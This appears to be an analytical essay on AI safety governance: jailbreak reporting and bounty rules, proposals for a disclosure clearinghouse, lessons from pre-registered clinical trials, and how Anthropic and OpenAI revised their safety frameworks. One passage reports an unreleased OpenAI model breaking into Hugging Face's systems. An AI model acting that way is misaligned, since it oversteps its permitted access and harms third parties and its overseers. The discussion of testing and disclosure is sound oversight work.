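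Barton-Cooper hunts for jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of the developers, so both have a stake in the subject. But their account of the rules is easy to check. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks, which outsiders must apply to join and which require them to sign agreements not to disclose their findings. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* lists among its aims giving people "one central legitimate channel" for reporting public jailbreaks. Yet participants need permission to discuss even fixed jailbreaks elsewhere, and it is unclear whether they may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

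Anthropic's newer programme for hacking jailbreaks shows that other rules are possible. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement, publish it after settling the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. The programme doesn't pay for findings and covers only cybersecurity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic made it more open because the government had just forced Fable 5 off the market.

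One proposal would have every developer accept reports all year, publish its severity criteria and let researchers discuss their work in general terms after a fix. A researcher who disputed a rating could appeal to an independent expert. The company's leaders would have to sign off on any decision to overrule the expert, and the case would appear in published statistics. This would take few resources to adopt and would reveal habitual under-rating.

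Their longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, rate them on one scale, warn all the affected companies at once and let the finder publish after a limited time. Software security has had a similar system since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute began taking reports of flaws and coordinating fixes among the affected companies. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process, though it depends on developers choosing to respond.

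CNAS would give much of this work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency. The two agencies would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it and its variants on other companies' models, rate it and decide when to tell the public. Government testers can handle secret material, and officials are more likely to trust their own agencies' rating than a company's. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it may sometimes gain from keeping a flaw quiet, and researchers in other countries may not want to send it their findings. The NSA also reportedly wanted emergency controls on Anthropic's models before anybody reported the jailbreak. An independent clearinghouse with a government agency among its testers might win more trust from both sides.

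The rating has to be quick. In June, officials issued an order about a day after hearing about the jailbreak, while a careful test of a method on 20 difficult targets could easily take a week. A clearinghouse could publish a provisional rating on the first day, based on the highest capability gain that the evidence had not ruled out. It could also state which test could lower the rating and when the result is due.

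## When the bar itself may be changed

A company that sets a bar, tests against it and rates the failures found later will eventually want to change the bar. It may be right to, because models, attackers and tests all change within months. But if the company can change the bar after any disappointing result, the bar doesn't constrain it.

### When researchers had to name their outcome first

Medical research also offers evidence for fixing criteria in advance, and the stakes there are far higher than in the hiring experiments. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute between 1970 and 2012. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25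 later trials, only two (8%) did.

Researchers registered all 25 later trials on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, before publishing them, and stated which outcome they would judge the treatment by. None of the earlier teams had done this. They could measure deaths, strokes and blood pressure, then present whichever had improved as the point of the trial. Seven of the 30 earlier papers named no main outcome. Of the 25 registered trials, 12 found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the main outcome, and these might have looked like successes if the researchers had been free to choose the outcome afterwards.

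Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the drop. The share of trials that used placebos barely changed (60% before 2000 and 64% after), so a shift towards comparing new treatments with good existing ones, which are harder to beat, doesn't seem to explain it. Industry funding should have pushed results upwards, and 23 of the 25 later trials had some. They found it harder to rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving new treatments less to add. The Institute had also become more involved in running the trials. Because only the trials after 2000 were registered, the data can't separate the effect of registration from that of other changes around the same time, and Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop.

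Psychology shows a similar gap. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 152 ordinary papers with 71 registered reports, for which a journal reviews the study plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. The data supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Scheel and colleagues think a plausible reason is that the format makes it harder to publish only positive results or to produce false ones. But some researchers may have chosen the format for ideas they already doubted.

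The 96% is suspicious even without the comparison. Psychologists commonly aim for studies with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, so even if every hypothesis were true, only about 80% of such studies would confirm it. Unless the studies were much more sensitive than usual, some kind of selection must account for part of the excess. Neither comparison was an experiment, but both agree with the results of the hiring experiment.

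### How a safeguard test differs from a trial

A company testing a safeguard has the same freedom that heart researchers had before 2000, unless it names its measure in advance.

Carelessness, however, has opposite effects in the two cases. A drug sponsor hopes to find a difference, which sloppy measurement tends to hide. A company testing its safeguards hopes to find nothing, so unskilled testers, short sessions and a lenient judge help it pass. The criterion for the hospital example therefore fixed the testers, their hours and the judge as well as the result.

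Unlike most drug researchers, an AI company has good reasons to revise its test plan, because attackers adapt to published results and developers repair their safeguards between rounds. The company also can't publish the whole plan, because the test questions could help attackers and let its own staff train for the test. It could instead give a sealed copy to an outsider and publish only the required result and the date.

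Clinical trial registration spread because outsiders insisted on it. A 1997 US law created a registry for clinical trials, and a few years later many leading journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance. AI companies face no requirement as strict, and have mostly written and revised their own rules.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI loosened their rules

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. It consisted largely of capability thresholds, each tied to a stricter set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3 was mainly meant for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons.

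The ASL-3 rules include a security standard to stop people from stealing the model. Until May 2025, the standard covered all insiders except highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. Anthropic then excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. It gives two reasons in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It was worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft, and few employees would be capable of the theft anyway.

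This argument is plausible but incomplete. It covers how likely the two events are and leaves out how long each would last. Anthropic can block a jailbreak, but nobody can recall a stolen model once a thief has posted it online. The timing is also awkward, because Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time the same month, and in October 2024 it had already clarified which thieves the standard covered. Anthropic listed nothing in the change log that it had learned since then. It seems to have moved the standard, though only slightly, and it did record the change.

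The February 2026 change was much larger. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed in the first version to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and the company wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

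The policy's main reason is that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its chance to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post published the same day. It had found its thresholds more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models existed. Governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest protections. Anthropic added that it could have kept its promise by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

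An executive made the argument about rivals more bluntly, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

Critics raised the change again in November. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signers accuse the company of using "safety branding" to court investors while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* links the accusation to the pause commitment that Anthropic dropped in February.

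"Weakened" is fair. "Quietly" is unfair to the February change, which Anthropic explained at length, but it fits the May 2025 footnote better. The signers also conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" without describing what a safe one would do. They include the founder of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development, and people who want development to go faster, so they would probably struggle to agree on a description. Their accusation may still be true, but Anthropic can't meet a standard that nobody has defined.

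OpenAI made its own rules conditional on its rivals ten months before Anthropic did. In April 2025, when it announced a new version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's, though it did not specify.

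The sentence drew immediate criticism (Fortune, 2025). One problem is that the least careful company can trigger the change. If OpenAI loosens its rules because of a rival, another company with a similar clause can cite OpenAI to loosen its own. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

Developers sometimes tighten their rules instead. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework and tightening its safeguards. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, was nearing the framework's "critical" level for hacking. OpenAI also paused some training. The break-in and Astra's progress were good reasons to revise the framework, but OpenAI was doing so in the same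 weeks that it was deciding what the framework required for a model with Astra's abilities. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the critical level.

### What twelve companies have promised

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety policies of 12 companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each policy on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores predate Anthropic's February revision. The table shows the median for each group of criteria beside the score a company would get by copying the best practice found at any of the 12.

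| Group of criteria | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

A company that adopted all the best existing practices would score 54% overall, so most of these companies could improve a great deal without inventing new practices. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow practices from older industries.

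Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept. They found thresholds that depend on words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable criteria. Some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. Without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat. Several companies also measure their risk against competitors', which Stelling and colleagues warn could lead the whole industry to weaken its standards.

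Stelling and colleagues graded companies' documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. The grading is partly subjective, and the criteria come from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on this assessment. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a company is dangerous, but good evidence that it has made few commitments outsiders can hold it to.

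The law may make this worse. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own published frameworks, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is small for companies of this size, but their lawyers will still prefer "may consider" to "will" because vague commitments are hard to violate.

### How a bar sinks without anyone deciding to lower it

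The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, past rubber seals that the cold had stiffened. The joint's designers had not expected gas to damage the seals at all. But engineers found erosion after a flight in 1981, studied it, and concluded that enough of the seal remained to hold. They found erosion again on later flights, sometimes worse, and each time the shuttle had come home safely. On the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold, and managers overruled them.

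The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who spent years studying the records of these decisions, argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers followed their procedures and did not knowingly break the rules to meet a schedule. At each step they accepted slightly more damage to the seals than before, because the previous amount had done no harm. She calls this the normalization of deviance. The managers never had to defend flying with seals that did not work as designed, because nobody at any meeting proposed it.

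A milder version of the pattern appears in Anthropic's records. Its first policy required it to test its models at least every three months. In October 2024, the company disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late and had designed one set without the safety margin that the policy mentioned (Anthropic, 2026). It judged that these lapses and two others posed minimal risk. In its new policy, it extended the interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin.

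Each decision has a sensible explanation. Anthropic said that the shorter interval had pushed its staff to test often instead of testing well, and that nobody could yet calculate the right margin with confidence. Some rules turn out to be bad, and people often discover this by failing to follow them. But a company that departs from a rule, sees no harm and then rewrites the rule to fit should worry about what it will do next time. Anthropic reduced the danger by publishing the lapses beside the new rule, so other people can notice if it happens again.

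### When a fixed bar does harm

A company that never changes its bar runs a different risk. People who know how others will measure them tend to improve the measurement, and the economist Charles Goodhart warned in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. If the bar is 200 hours of expert work, a company could limit how many requests testers may send each hour, which would raise the hours without making the safeguard harder to beat. If the bar limits refusals in a random sample of harmless requests, the company could refuse nearly everything in a small field, such as virology, and barely raise the total.

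A goal can be easy to game even if nobody intends to. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method of finding jailbreaks that would match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached the goal in October, almost three months early, by comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. That may be a real achievement, but Anthropic also runs the bounty, and the goal would have been easier to meet if few good hackers took part. Anthropic keeps the original wording and date on the same page, so readers can at least see what it had promised.

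A bar can also be wrong from the start. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, one of the early heart trials that Kaplan and Irvin counted, tested drugs that calm irregular heartbeats. Doctors had been giving them to heart attack survivors because those with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did calm the heartbeats, but patients who took them were more likely to die than patients who didn't. Anyone who judged the drugs only by heartbeats would have kept approving them. A safeguard test that counts blocked messages could mislead a company in the same way if the few messages that get through are the ones that help somebody build a weapon.

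### A rule for honest revision

Companies, critics and officials need a way to correct a bad bar that doesn't also let them avoid a good one. Trial registries partly solve this problem by letting researchers change a registered plan while keeping the earlier versions. A fuller rule for safeguards would have five parts.

1. Whoever changes the bar publishes the new version beside the old one, with the date and every difference marked.
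2. They give their grounds, and separate what they have learned since writing the old version from what they knew already.
3. They judge any model already under test by the version in force when the test began.
4. Somebody with no stake in the result approves the change.
5. They score past results under both versions and publish the two sets of scores.

Scoring past results under both the old and new bars catches changes that look harmless as written. Suppose a company has tested six models, of which four pass under the old bar and five under the new one. If the additional model is an old one that has since caused no trouble, the old bar may have been too strict. If it is the model the company wants to sell next month, whoever approves changes should need a very good reason to agree.

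The rule should also apply to people who raise the bar. An official who learns something alarming during a test can still stop the release at once, but he should say openly that the model passed the bar he had set, then publish the new bar and his reasons. Nobody did this in the dispute over Fable 5, where there was no agreed bar to revise. Likewise, a critic who raises his demand because of a new method of attack should say that the system he was satisfied with in January would fail his new test.

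### Anthropic's February revision under the rule

Anthropic did fairly well on publication. It kept both versions online and explained the change on the day it took effect. But its website has no copy with the differences marked for version 3.0, the largest change, though it has one for version 2.2 and for each version after 3.0. The change log describes version 3.0 only as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to the post.

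Anthropic had both old and new reasons for the change. It had learned that the biology tests were ambiguous by running them. But it says it recognised from the beginning that some later protections would probably be difficult or impossible for one company. It had hoped that governments would help by then, and they had not. Its main argument, that pausing alone could make the world less safe, concerns a situation that "has not yet arisen", in the policy's words. Preparing for that situation in advance is reasonable, but Anthropic was dropping a promise because of a forecast.

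The timing was only just defensible. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for AI that can do AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. It replaced the policy two weeks later. Anthropic was right to judge Opus 4.6 under the old rules, but it changed those rules when it could see that a model would soon test them.

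The approval step is the weakest part of this process. Under the policy, the chief executive and another senior member of staff propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in Anthropic. Of everyone involved, the trustees have the least to gain from a lower bar, but the board doesn't need their consent. Since April they have been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve its choice of reviewers. Anthropic could also let them veto any change that weakens the policy.

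Scoring under both versions would have shown little in February, because Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but a great deal by November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a 10 November filing in which Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. It based this on the models it expected to build rather than those it had. The old policy contained a similar threshold, and crossing it would probably have obliged Anthropic to have much stronger protections in place or pause. The new policy requires plans, published reports and, in some circumstances, an outside review.

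Even so, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. This is evidence against the view that Anthropic gave up its promise so that it would never have to stop. But because the company judges its own progress, it could declare itself satisfied too early, and the article mentions no test that would settle the matter.

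In Version 3.0, Anthropic still promises to delay if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell. Before February, Anthropic had to stop unless it could show that its protections were adequate. Now it has to stop only if it has this evidence about its competitors, so it can carry on when it doesn't know.

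Anthropic could have kept the pause as its rule, with an exception for competition. For example, it could have promised to pause unless a rival had already released an equally capable model with weaker protections and an outsider had confirmed this. OpenAI's clause is closer to that form, because its requirements stay in force until a rival does something that OpenAI can point to in public. Anthropic openly lowered the bar in February and had some good reasons, but those reasons didn't require a promise as weak as the one it made.

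There will soon be an opportunity to write such rules for several companies at once. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump in which they agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Reuters reported in December that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Those standards could require an auditor's approval before a company lowers a safety bar. Because the companies will pay the auditors, the standards should also prevent a company from dismissing an auditor for refusing.
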